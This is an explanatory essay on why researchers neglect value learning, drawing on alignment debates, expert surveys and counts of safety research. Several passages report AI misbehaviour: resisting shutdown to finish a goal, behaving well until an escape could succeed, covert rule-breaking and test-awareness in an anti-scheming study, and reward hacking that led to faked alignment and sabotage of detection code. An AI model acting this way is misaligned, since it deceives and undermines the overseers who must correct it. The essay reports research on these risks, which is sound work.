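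They also discussed a smaller test, in which a system would watch experts play Atari games, infer what the score was and then try to beat them. Christiano agreed that this could probably do better than copying the players. But he thought the system could reach perfect play only by relying heavily on the assumption that the reward is simple and giving less weight to what the players did. That assumption is reasonable for an Atari score, but much less so for everything a person cares about.

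Cannell later told another commenter, Wei Dai, that learning values correctly would be a challenge but was "closely related to general AGI challenges". If that's true, people who build AGI will solve much of value learning along the way. This doesn't answer Christiano's objection that even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough.

Dai also worried that an AI could cause a disaster by being confident and wrong about values even once. He thought asking people for guidance would be slow and expensive for a machine that thinks much faster than they do, so developers who were willing to ask less often would have an advantage. He also said he didn't know what his own values were in very unfamiliar situations, so he couldn't simply tell an AI what they were.

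### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How serious these problems are depends on how much the machine has to learn. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes that Christiano distinguished. An ambitious value learner works out what someone wants over the very long term, so it could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. A narrow value learner works out what someone is trying to do at the moment, such as schedule an appointment.

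*What Is Narrow Value Learning?*, part of a series of posts on value learning, defines the narrow version as producing the behaviour we want in some limited domain, and gives imitation as the simplest form. Narrow value learning doesn't have to work in new circumstances, but ambitious value learning does, which makes it particularly hard because people haven't yet developed criteria for judging situations that nobody has faced.

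When Maya asks for the next episode, a narrow value learner could play it, but an ambitious one would have to determine whether she is making a mistake. RLHF is mostly narrow value learning, so the claim that value learning is neglected applies to the ambitious kind.

However, narrow value learning might be enough. Christiano concludes in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* that people working on the control of advanced AI were too quick to dismiss it. If AI assistants help people with their short-term goals, those people can carry out very sophisticated plans and think more carefully about what they want in the long run. On this view, a laboratory that improves RLHF is working on an important part of the problem even if nobody there thinks about humanity's long-term values.

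One difficulty is that a narrow goal doesn't necessarily lead to modest behaviour. An AI that cares only about scheduling an appointment, and pursues that goal as effectively as possible, has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before the appointment is in the calendar. A narrow learner also needs people to keep correcting it as circumstances change, which works only while they can tell when it has gone wrong.

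### Waiting until the design is known

One reason to postpone value learning, as Kaufman points out, is that work done before anyone knows how AGI will be designed may not apply to it.

This argument holds only if there is no visible path to AGI. People who think current methods will lead to AGI can't use it, because they believe they already know roughly what the design will be. If they also expect AGI soon, they don't have much time to wait. Rodriguez, introducing a September 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, writes that nobody knows how to specify the values of superintelligent systems and that we might have only a few more years to work it out.

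Russell opposes postponing safety work for a different reason. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he says that building AI first and making it safe later is like having to make whatever comes out of an alien spaceship safe for humanity. He wants researchers to build systems that are safe by construction, and thinks AI should become more like aviation and nuclear power.

The comparison understates how much control developers have. They choose what a neural network learns from, and they can test it, retrain it or decide not to release it. But Russell could be right that some designs are very hard to make safe afterwards. Some of the work on value learning also doesn't depend on the design. The uncertainty about what Maya wants would be the same for any machine that learns from her choices, which is why Ng and Russell could study a version of the problem in 2000.

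A researcher can also have a design in mind and still want to deal with safety later. Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the future of AI in The Trajectory's *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*. He doesn't expect large language models to lead to AGI, and has compared them to airships, which were very successful before aeroplanes overtook them. He is trying to work out the learning algorithm of the human cortex instead. He hopes that AGI will develop gradually and that people will notice problems and adapt.

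Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, replied to George in 2024. They agree on most of the technical questions, including that AGI will probably use something like the cortex's algorithm. George concludes that he should find out how the algorithm works, but Byrnes thinks somebody first needs to find out how to give such a system good motives. Since they see much the same path to AGI but disagree about what to work on first, believing in a path can't be enough to explain the neglect of value learning.

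Byrnes argues that understanding the cortex won't solve the problem of motives, because he thinks human drives such as hunger, pain and the desire for friendship come mainly from other parts of the brain. He gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and wouldn't become kind to its opponents. An AGI's designers would have to decide which drives to give it.

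He also gives several reasons to doubt that people would adapt in time:

- People have known for a long time that a pandemic could kill a huge number of them, and they still haven't prepared properly.
- Hardly anyone pays attention to a new kind of AI until it works very well. By then, there might be only a couple of years, or no time at all, between the first obvious problems and a system that nobody can stop.
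- People who plan a coup don't usually make a series of feeble attempts first. An AI that wanted to escape human control might also behave well until it expected to succeed.
- Alignment could take a long time even with plenty of chances to experiment. Doctors have been able to study millions of cancer patients, and people still die of cancer.

The point about new kinds of AI seems weaker for language models, which Byrnes deliberately left aside. Millions of people use them, and developers have found many problems while the models were still easy to switch off. His comparison with cancer is harder to answer. Even if people notice the problem early and try hard to fix it, as George hopes, they might not have a solution when they need one.

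In his exchange with Cannell, Christiano said his outlook wouldn't change much if he thought there was a 75% chance that researchers would solve the problem once it became relevant. A 25% chance that they wouldn't is still a good reason to start early.

### Leaving it to better models

The second reason to postpone is that better models will understand human values anyway. An AI that is good at predicting people has to learn what they care about, so on this view improving AI in general also makes progress on value learning.

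This view assumes that a system will learn a great deal about people as it becomes more capable on the way to AGI, but it doesn't assume when AGI will arrive. Cannell held a version of it in 2015, long before any chatbot answered moral questions sensibly.

Language models have made the argument much stronger. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) discusses whether leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is very hard, should now think it is easier. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an ordinary person. Developers can get explicit judgements from it, which they could in principle use as a goal for another system. He thought this solved a large part of the problem of specifying values.

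Barnett's critics replied that getting an AI to care about people was always the hard part, and that MIRI had never claimed that understanding ethics would be hard for an AI. Barnett was not saying that GPT-4 cares about people. One critic recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. A defender replied that Barnett was talking about how people should have changed their minds since 2007, so a correct prediction made that late didn't refute him.

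Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "human values". Barnett and most commenters on his post used it to mean what you'd learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in different situations. MIRI's researchers meant something closer to what people would want if they knew much more and had thought much longer. You can learn a lot about the first from GPT-4, but nobody knows how to check its answers about the second.

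I think Barnett was right that language models are real progress on specifying values. They even provide some of what Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't provide. Millions of people have written that they stay up too late and wish they didn't, so we can use a language model to infer that Maya may well be making a mistake. Writing is also behaviour, and a model that learns from it has to assume that much of it is true, but that assumption is fairly good for bedtimes.

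A model that gives good answers to ordinary questions may still be a bad goal for a powerful AI. Suppose it rates 999 out of 1,000 plans correctly and wrongly rates the other one as excellent. Someone who tries it on a few plans will probably never notice. But an AI that searches 10,000 plans for the highest-rated one will find about ten of these errors, and it may well choose one of them. The more plans the AI searches, the more its choice depends on the model's mistakes.

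A LessWrong user called orthonormal raised a similar problem under Kaj_Sotala's post. He was worried about things that would be possible only with very advanced technology, or ways of manipulating people that nobody had thought of. Human judgements don't cover these cases, so an AI could extend those judgements in many ways. He wasn't worried that an AI would mistake familiar kinds of suffering for something good.

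Another user, Houshalter, asked what would stop an AI from learning that "good" means whatever makes its programmer say "good", in which case it might torture the programmer into saying it. Kyre answered that the training data would include pictures of torture labelled "bad", and that with enough varied examples, strange interpretations become much more complicated than the right one. This is a good answer for cases that resemble the examples, but it helps less with orthonormal's cases, where several reasonable interpretations could fit all the examples equally well.

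### Trusting RLHF and its successors

One argument for postponing work on value learning is that RLHF and the methods based on it already work. Chatbots mostly do what people ask and refuse many harmful requests. Of the arguments for postponing, this one depends most on a visible path to AGI. It is strong only for someone who thinks AGI will come from extending current methods, because we may learn very little from this success if AGI turns out to be a completely different kind of system.

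Such a person can also point out that developers can test these methods on smaller models. If a technique works on small and medium-sized models, it will often work on somewhat larger ones, and developers should see signs if it starts to fail. On this view, alignment becomes ordinary engineering. The usual reply is that the approach will fail when AI systems make plans that people can't evaluate. RLHF depends on a person being able to tell which of two outputs is better, and the robot that only seemed to grasp an object shows what can happen when they can't.

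Two studies from 2025 give some idea of how well the newer methods work. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from users. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

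That is a large improvement, but the models often noticed that they were being tested. The researchers found that the models behaved worse when less aware of the testing, so awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement. The remaining 0.4% could also matter for a system that makes millions of decisions.

The other study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real ones. As expected, it learned to cheat. But it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including pretending to be aligned and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

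The researchers then applied RLHF using ordinary chat conversations. The model behaved well in conversation-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Training on more varied situations helped. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which apparently stopped it from connecting cheating with being malicious in general.

These results partly support both sides. Standard RLHF taught the model how to behave in conversations without changing how it behaved elsewhere, which is what you'd expect if it hadn't learned the values its developers wanted. But the researchers found the problem and fixed most of it with fairly small changes to the training, which is how ordinary engineering is supposed to work. A problem that appeared only in situations nobody had thought to test would be much more worrying.

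A researcher can have strong confidence in current methods for building AI and still doubt that they are enough to align it. Pachocki, for example, expects scaling to keep working but doesn't think any laboratory has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

Some researchers think that no method of this kind can be enough by itself. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues this about any approach that treats alignment as optimising a formal representation of values, whether that is a reward function, a set of written principles or a learned model of preferences. He gives three reasons: facts about how people behave don't entail how they ought to behave, human values are plural and can't all be measured on a single scale, and no fixed description of values will suit every situation an AI might face.

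The first reason resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and the second clearly applies to RLHF, which reduces everything good about an answer to one score. But Spizzirri's argument is philosophical and doesn't test any system. Children also learn values from what other people do and say, and most turn out well enough to be trusted with a good deal. The argument also allows that RLHF could work as part of a larger approach that includes human oversight.

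Researchers may not have thought enough about what they are trying to teach AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values. They rely heavily on preferences instead, which can reduce complicated ideas to a choice between two options. Developers are also starting to replace human judges with AI-generated data and AI judges. This makes feedback much cheaper, but if the AI judges have learned the wrong lesson from people, the models trained on their feedback may learn it too.

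### Working on what can be measured

The last reason is about careers, and it doesn't depend on when or how AGI will arrive. Researchers get jobs, publications and funding for progress that other people can measure, and progress on ambitious value learning is hard to measure. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but nobody knows what Maya would want after years of thinking about it, so there is no known answer to check an AI's guess against.

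This works better as an explanation of why researchers might neglect value learning than as a justification for neglecting it. Cannell gave a simple version of the explanation in 2015, when he wrote that people in AI weren't working on the problem because "it's not where the money is .. yet". He expected inverse reinforcement learning to become important later, once AI systems were much larger and had less to learn from directly imitating experts.

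His better argument for working on measurable problems was that machine learning has often advanced by moving from toy problems to harder ones. Researchers started with small images of handwritten digits, and the methods that worked eventually led to systems that could recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. Inferring the score of an Atari game could be a similar first step towards inferring human values.

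Dai thought this might be a reasonable way to start, but he doubted that small steps would lead all the way to values that people can't describe. He also pointed out that a system could do well on every test and later make a terrible mistake in a situation the tests didn't cover. Cannell admitted that the most important situations are future ones that nobody can test yet.

Christiano expected that controlling AI would eventually become economically important and that people would then work on it if they needed to. This has happened to some extent. RLHF became a standard method largely because it made language models more useful, and companies now have strong commercial reasons to stop their models from misbehaving.

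But customers pay for behaviour they can see. If a model has learned people's values slightly wrong, and the error would matter only once the model had much more power, fixing it earns nothing today. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to produce a lot of narrow value learning and much less of the ambitious kind.

If this is the main reason for the neglect, a good way to measure progress on ambitious value learning would probably reduce it, while persuading researchers that AGI is near or far away wouldn't change much.

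## What researchers say about priorities in surveys and interviews

Researchers might put off value learning because AGI seems far away, because they trust current methods, or because other work is better for their careers. AI Impacts has collected some of the evidence needed to tell these explanations apart. In the surveys that produced the HLMI dates, it also asked researchers how important alignment is and whether it's worth working on now.

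### How AI Impacts puts the problem

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows respondents a long passage by Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI could be dangerous. Russell is worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal, not about machines becoming conscious. Human values are hard to pin down, so the goal we give a machine may not quite match them. A capable machine will also have a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

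Russell adds that when a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a warehouse system might have $100 to divide between speed and safety checks (n = 2), with an objective that counts only speed (k = 1). It will spend the whole $100 on speed, even if the last $10 saves one second a day and would have prevented most of the accidents if spent on safety checks. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

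AI Impacts then asks whether Russell's argument points at an important problem. It also asks how, compared with other problems in AI, this one ranks in difficulty and in the value of working on it today. These questions are closely related to value learning, but someone could fully agree with Russell and prefer a different solution, such as limiting what AI systems can do.

The 2016 answers below come from the blog Slate Star Codex, and the later ones come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

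| Answer about Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Much less valuable to work on today | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| As valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% | 39% |
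| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |

In 2016, 70% of surveyed researchers thought the alignment problem was at least moderately important, but only about 8% thought it was more valuable to work on than other problems. By 2023, those figures had risen to 86% and 31%. The claim that hardly any researchers consider alignment urgent is therefore out of date, though most researchers still don't put it ahead of other work.

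### Why an important problem might not be urgent

Of the 2023 respondents, 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 31% rated it more valuable to work on than other problems. At least 23% must therefore have called it important without rating it more valuable to work on. There are several sensible ways to hold both views, even though they look inconsistent.

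Slate Star Codex suggested, based on the 2016 answers, that researchers found the problem plausible but didn't see much point in working on it yet. That was a reasonable interpretation when the average forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and 63% of respondents rated work on the problem as less valuable than work on other problems.

Another is to think the problem is too hard. The value of working on something depends on how much a solution would matter and how much an extra researcher would help. If solving A is worth ten times as much as solving B, but a year of work on A is only a tenth as likely to succeed, a year spent on either is worth the same. According to AI Impacts, 57% of respondents in 2023 thought Russell's problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 13% thought it was easier. The 2022 answers were almost identical.

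If many researchers were putting off value learning because they thought better models would solve it anyway, we'd expect more than 13% to call it easy. However, some of those who called it hard may have meant that it's hard today and will get easier as AI improves.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 possible AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* ranks the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme concern". A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, behind misinformation, mass manipulation of opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous groups making weapons and unfair bias. Many of these problems already exist, and a researcher who wants to reduce the harm from AI could reasonably start with them.

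Only the first of these explanations depends on when AGI will arrive. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so we can't tell directly how many thought it was too early. But if that were the main reason, people who expect AGI sooner should be more likely to consider the work valuable now.

### More safety research, but by whom?

AI Impacts also asks whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share of respondents who wanted it prioritised more was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2023, 8% wanted it prioritised less.

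In 2017 Scott Alexander, who mentioned that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend, wrote on Slate Star Codex that the next survey might "break the 50% mark", and it easily did.

The 70% who said "more" to safety research is much larger than the 31% who considered Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems. Part of the reason is that AI Impacts defines safety research very broadly, including making models easier to interpret, proving mathematically that AI software behaves as specified, and research on policy. Someone who wants more of any of these can say "more" without caring about Russell's problem.

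Respondents can also say that society should prioritise safety without giving up anything themselves, because somebody else can do the work and another budget can pay for it. But when AI Impacts asks how Russell's problem compares with other problems in AI, many respondents presumably compare it with the one they work on. A researcher who has spent eight years on computer vision has good reasons to think her field is valuable, and those reasons had nothing to do with AGI when she chose it.

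The large majority in favor of safety research is good evidence that most published researchers don't oppose it, but weak evidence that they would do any of it themselves.

### Whether priorities changed when the dates did

Researchers' average estimate of the time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, and then to 24 by October 2023. If shorter estimates make researchers consider alignment more urgent, their priorities should have changed most between 2022 and 2023.

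We can score the answers about the value of working on the problem today from −2 for "much less valuable" to +2 for "much more valuable", with 0 for "as valuable". The average was about −0.75 in 2016, −0.15 in 2022 and +0.02 in 2023. It rose by 0.60 from 2016 to 2022, while the predicted wait fell by eight years, but by only 0.17 from 2022 to 2023, while the predicted wait fell by thirteen.

The other answers show the same pattern more strongly. Support for more safety research grew by 19 points in the first period and two in the second. The share who put Russell's problem among the most important in the field rose from 5% to 21%, then fell to 13%, even though ChatGPT launched that year and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI.

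This comparison is rough. The first period lasted six years and the second about 14 months, and researchers may need time to rethink their priorities after changing their minds about a date. The 2022 sample was also small, with only 263 answers to the question about safety research. But the pattern doesn't fit the idea that priorities simply follow timelines. Something else must have made alignment seem more worthwhile between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved. Perhaps useful alignment work became easier to think of, since RLHF and large language models both appeared in those years.

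By December 2024, researchers were somewhat more worried about disaster. Portfolio reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The average rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer this question with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and 47% of the 2023 respondents had already given at least 10%, so only a few more had to do so to move the median from 5% to 10%.

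People can also fear a disaster without wanting to work on preventing it. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that nobody can do much about it may sensibly work on something else.

### Comparing people with early and late dates

To find out whether believing AGI is near raises or lowers the priority researchers give alignment, we need to compare individuals. If those who expect HLMI within ten years rate work on Russell's problem as less valuable than those who expect it in fifty, that would support the claim that seeing AGI as near leads to neglect. If they rate it as more valuable, that would support the prediction that it leads to urgency.

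*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* doesn't report this comparison. Slate Star Codex says earlier research found only a modest correlation between short timelines and high estimates of risk, but gives no figure. Estimates of risk are also an imperfect measure of priorities, because someone can think AI is dangerous and still think working on alignment today is pointless.

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check whether respondents' dates for HLMI correlate with how valuable they thought it was to work on Russell's problem. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave usable dates and 1,321 answered the question about value. If AI Impacts assigned the two questions independently, roughly 800 people answered both. The standard error of a correlation would then be about 0.035, so a correlation of 0.1, positive or negative, would probably be detectable.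 An analyst would have to treat people who gave years separately from people who gave probabilities, because the wording of the question strongly affects the dates.

Even this comparison would show only whether believing AGI is near affects what researchers work on, not whether seeing a clear path to it does. AI Impacts asks when HLMI will arrive, but not whether current methods will get there.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* comes closest to comparing respondents by belief when it groups them by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It reports that 71% of those who had thought about it a lot gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it only a little. But another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for people who had "thought more". If that were the same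 group, its median would have to be above 10%. Either the groups differ or one of the tables contains a mistake, so it would be unwise to rely on the 71%.

The breakdown by citations is more useful for judging leading researchers. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The most cited researchers don't seem less worried than respondents overall, but this doesn't show what they think is worth working on.

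The Cybernews poll of October 2026 gives a rough picture of people who expect AGI very soon. Two thirds of its 103 respondents thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use of AI, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Another 28.2% chose economic and political effects, including the concentration of power in a few companies, and fewer chose misaligned AI.

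Fewer than 28.2% of respondents therefore considered misalignment the main danger. Since 66% expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here, at least 38% of all respondents must have held that view of AGI but considered something else the main danger.

That is consistent with the claim about neglect, but it would also be consistent with hardly anyone putting misalignment first, whatever their timeline. The published totals don't show whether the people who expect AGI later were more or less concerned about misalignment. Most of the sample also didn't see a clear path to AGI. Playtech reports that 19.4% thought current methods were enough, while another 26.2% thought they might be.

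### How fast they want AI to advance

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 were split almost evenly between wanting slower and faster AI progress, although people who think AGI is near and alignment is unsolved might be expected to want more time. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current speed, and 38% faster progress (including 16% who chose "much faster").

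In AAAI's 2025 survey, 70% of those who answered opposed a halt to research aimed at AGI that would last until people can fully control such systems. They could still be concerned about safety. A complete halt is an extreme policy, and someone could oppose it because it might never end, because they don't think AGI is coming, or because they'd rather slow the research down.

Alliancy reports that in the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and about a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. A majority therefore wanted less speed, but most of that majority chose slowing down over a pause. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) says that a survey with apparently the same result is a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety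 campaigners.

More respondents wanted to slow down in the Cybernews poll, where most expected AGI within five years, than in the 2023 survey, where about a fifth expected HLMI within ten. This is consistent with the urgency prediction, but the samples and questions differ, and a lot happened in the three years between the two surveys. The Cybernews poll took place shortly after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity.

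It is also unclear how wanting AI to slow down relates to value learning. Some people want a slowdown to give alignment researchers more time, but others worry about jobs, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies. The ranking of dangers in the same poll suggests these other worries were more common.

### The reasons people give

AI Impacts also asked how much of the worry about AI's future dangers comes from misunderstanding the research. In 2023, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", down from 59% in 2022, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

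In 2016 AI Impacts also asked what the misunderstandings were, and 74 people wrote an answer. The largest specific category in the count by AI Impacts was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, which 13 respondents mentioned. Ten said that people overestimate what AI can already do, and nine that people underestimate the distance to systems that can handle open-ended tasks. Only two said that people think powerful AI is further away than it really is. (Some answers fell into more than one category.)

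These are the reasons of people who don't see a near-term path to AGI and thought the public was worrying too much or too early. Five people said that others wrongly expect AI to go beyond its programming, an objection someone could raise regardless of when they expected AGI. But none of the categories resembles "we know how to build AGI and will fix its values on the way".

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked whether they expected AGI and when, and then what they thought of arguments that a highly intelligent system might not do what its designers intended.

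About 75% of interviewees said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI. Of those, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years, 40% a date 50 to 200 years away, and 18% a later one, while 28% gave a very wide range. These figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one timeline. Another 22% of the whole sample thought AGI would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress in AI leading to it.

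Only about a quarter of the interviewees suggested that AGI might arrive within 50 years, and even fewer must have expected it within ten. Any reason that many interviewees gave must therefore have come largely from people who didn't see AGI as near.

The interviewees were split over whether the alignment argument was valid. The most common group of objections included the idea that researchers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI. Some also said that developers would catch problems by testing systems before release.

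This attitude underlies the building prediction, but it was common in a sample where most people thought AGI was at least several decades away. Belief in a clear near-term path therefore can't explain every case. Many researchers probably expect the same of any technology, because debugging is a normal part of their work.

Here is how the main reasons from the surveys and interviews relate to timelines:

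| Reason for giving alignment less priority | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | people who expect AGI late or never |
| Normal development and testing will solve it | anyone, and common among people who expected AGI late |
| Other harms from AI matter more | anyone, including many who expect AGI within five years |
| The problem is too hard to make progress on | anyone |

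Someone could give any of these reasons without seeing a clear near-term path to AGI. A laboratory researcher who does see one might find the second especially convincing, but Gates's sample included too few people who gave early dates for AGI to show whether this is common.

Gates also asked 55 of the interviewees about working on alignment themselves, and 13 (about 24%) were potentially interested. That share probably overstates interest in the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments or said that AGI would never happen. Most of the 13 said they would first need to learn more or find a specific research question. This fits the view that many researchers neglect value learning because it lacks a well-defined problem to start on.

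### How familiar researchers are with the arguments

Some researchers may give alignment a low priority because they don't know much about it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard the term "instrumental convergence", the standard name for Russell's second point, that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and gain resources.

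The experts fell broadly into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

People can hold either outlook whether they expect AGI soon or much later. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 as a very capable tool may think value learning is unnecessary because a person will always decide what the tool is for, while someone who expects it in 2070 as an agent with its own goals may start working on the problem now. If outlooks like these influence priorities more than dates do, that would help explain why the answers about Russell's problem changed so little when the predicted HLMI date moved 13 years closer.

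In 2024 Euan McLean published interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted for the research organisation FAR AI. Many expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up version of current language models, with some changes to the method and extra tools to let it act on its own. So some people who see a path to human-level AI through current methods still work on safety.

McLean chose FAR AI's interviewees for their work on safety, so the interviews can't show how common it is for researchers to see a path to AGI through current methods and still work on alignment. But they do rule out the strongest version of the claim, that seeing such a path always leads people to neglect alignment.

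Leading researchers outside safety may also treat some dangers as urgent. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 of them identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is 80%, compared with the 31% of AI Impacts' respondents who put Russell's problem ahead of other work. The comparison isn't exact, because it is easier to name a severe risk than to rank a research problem above your own, and automated research is dangerous for reasons besides misalignment. Still, the interviews don't support the idea that the people closest to the frontier are the most complacent.

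### Why stated reasons don't establish causes

If an analysis of the 2023 data found that people who expect AGI sooner consider alignment more valuable to work on, that could mean that expecting AGI soon makes people care about alignment. But people who work on alignment spend a lot of time with others who expect AGI soon, and may adopt their timelines. Or a third factor, such as reading a lot about future AI, could affect both. A correlation in the other direction would be just as ambiguous. Someone who joins a frontier laboratory for the salary might come to believe in its path to AGI and also work on whatever the laboratory assigns, without the belief or the work causing the other.

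Asking researchers why they chose their work doesn't settle whether beliefs about AGI shaped it, because people often don't know their own reasons. A roboticist who loves building robots may sincerely say that it is too early to work on alignment. If she became convinced that AGI was five years away, she might decide that current methods seem good enough and keep building robots. The two arguments may sometimes be different explanations for the same preference.

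The AI Impacts surveys contain one accidental experiment. AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents to give years and others to give probabilities, and those who gave years predicted that HLMI would arrive much sooner. If stating an early date makes people take alignment more seriously, the group that gave years should also rate Russell's problem as more valuable to work on. This test could show only a small part of any effect, because the wording may change what people say about HLMI without changing what they believe. But since respondents got their wording at random, a difference in priorities would be hard to explain by personality, employer or reading habits.

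Repeated surveys of the same people would be better. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or another team's 2019 survey, and asked them questions they had answered before. An analyst could compare each person's answers to check whether those who came to expect HLMI sooner also came to see alignment as more valuable. This would avoid the problem of different kinds of people answering each survey, though it would still record only what researchers say about their priorities.

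## What researchers and laboratories do

Researchers can say in a survey that alignment is important without doing anything about it. Publishing a paper, changing jobs or leaving expensive computers idle all require giving something up, so these choices are a better test of whether expecting AGI soon changes people's priorities.

### How much safety research there is

Safety research has grown quickly from almost nothing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers at three of the main AI conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019, and classed 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which hadn't taken place yet.

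The classifier had to separate safety from related subjects such as fairness and truthfulness, and the boundary is unclear. The count also excludes preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives a lower share for safety, about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023. ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find safety articles in a huge collection of academic literature and found about 45,000. Its definition of safety is much broader, which should raise the share. But it compares those articles with AI research of every kind, including work that would never appear at the top conferences, and its data ends before most of the recent growth.

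Headcounts are rougher. A count from September 2025 put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 600, up from 300 in 2022. It listed about 70 organisations and estimated the staff of each one, mostly from their websites. This method misses people who work on safety without belonging to a safety group. A researcher at one university centre said it had about 18 safety researchers, while the list gave 10.

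Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. But many of those employees are salespeople, lawyers and others who don't do research. If a third of all employees do research and all the safety staff are researchers, about 10% of the research staff work on safety.

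Olson's total includes about 200 people at OpenAI, while the list from six months earlier included 15. OpenAI may have hired some people in between, but most of the difference probably comes from how safety was defined. A headcount that can depend this much on the definition is weak evidence of a laboratory's priorities.

Published papers are also a poor guide to how laboratories divide their effort. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. But a commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety* points out that frontier laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. A laboratory could spend 95% of its effort on capabilities and still publish mostly safety papers.

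### How little of it is value learning

The conference count divides safety into 17 subfields, and none of them is value learning.

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12% |
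| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
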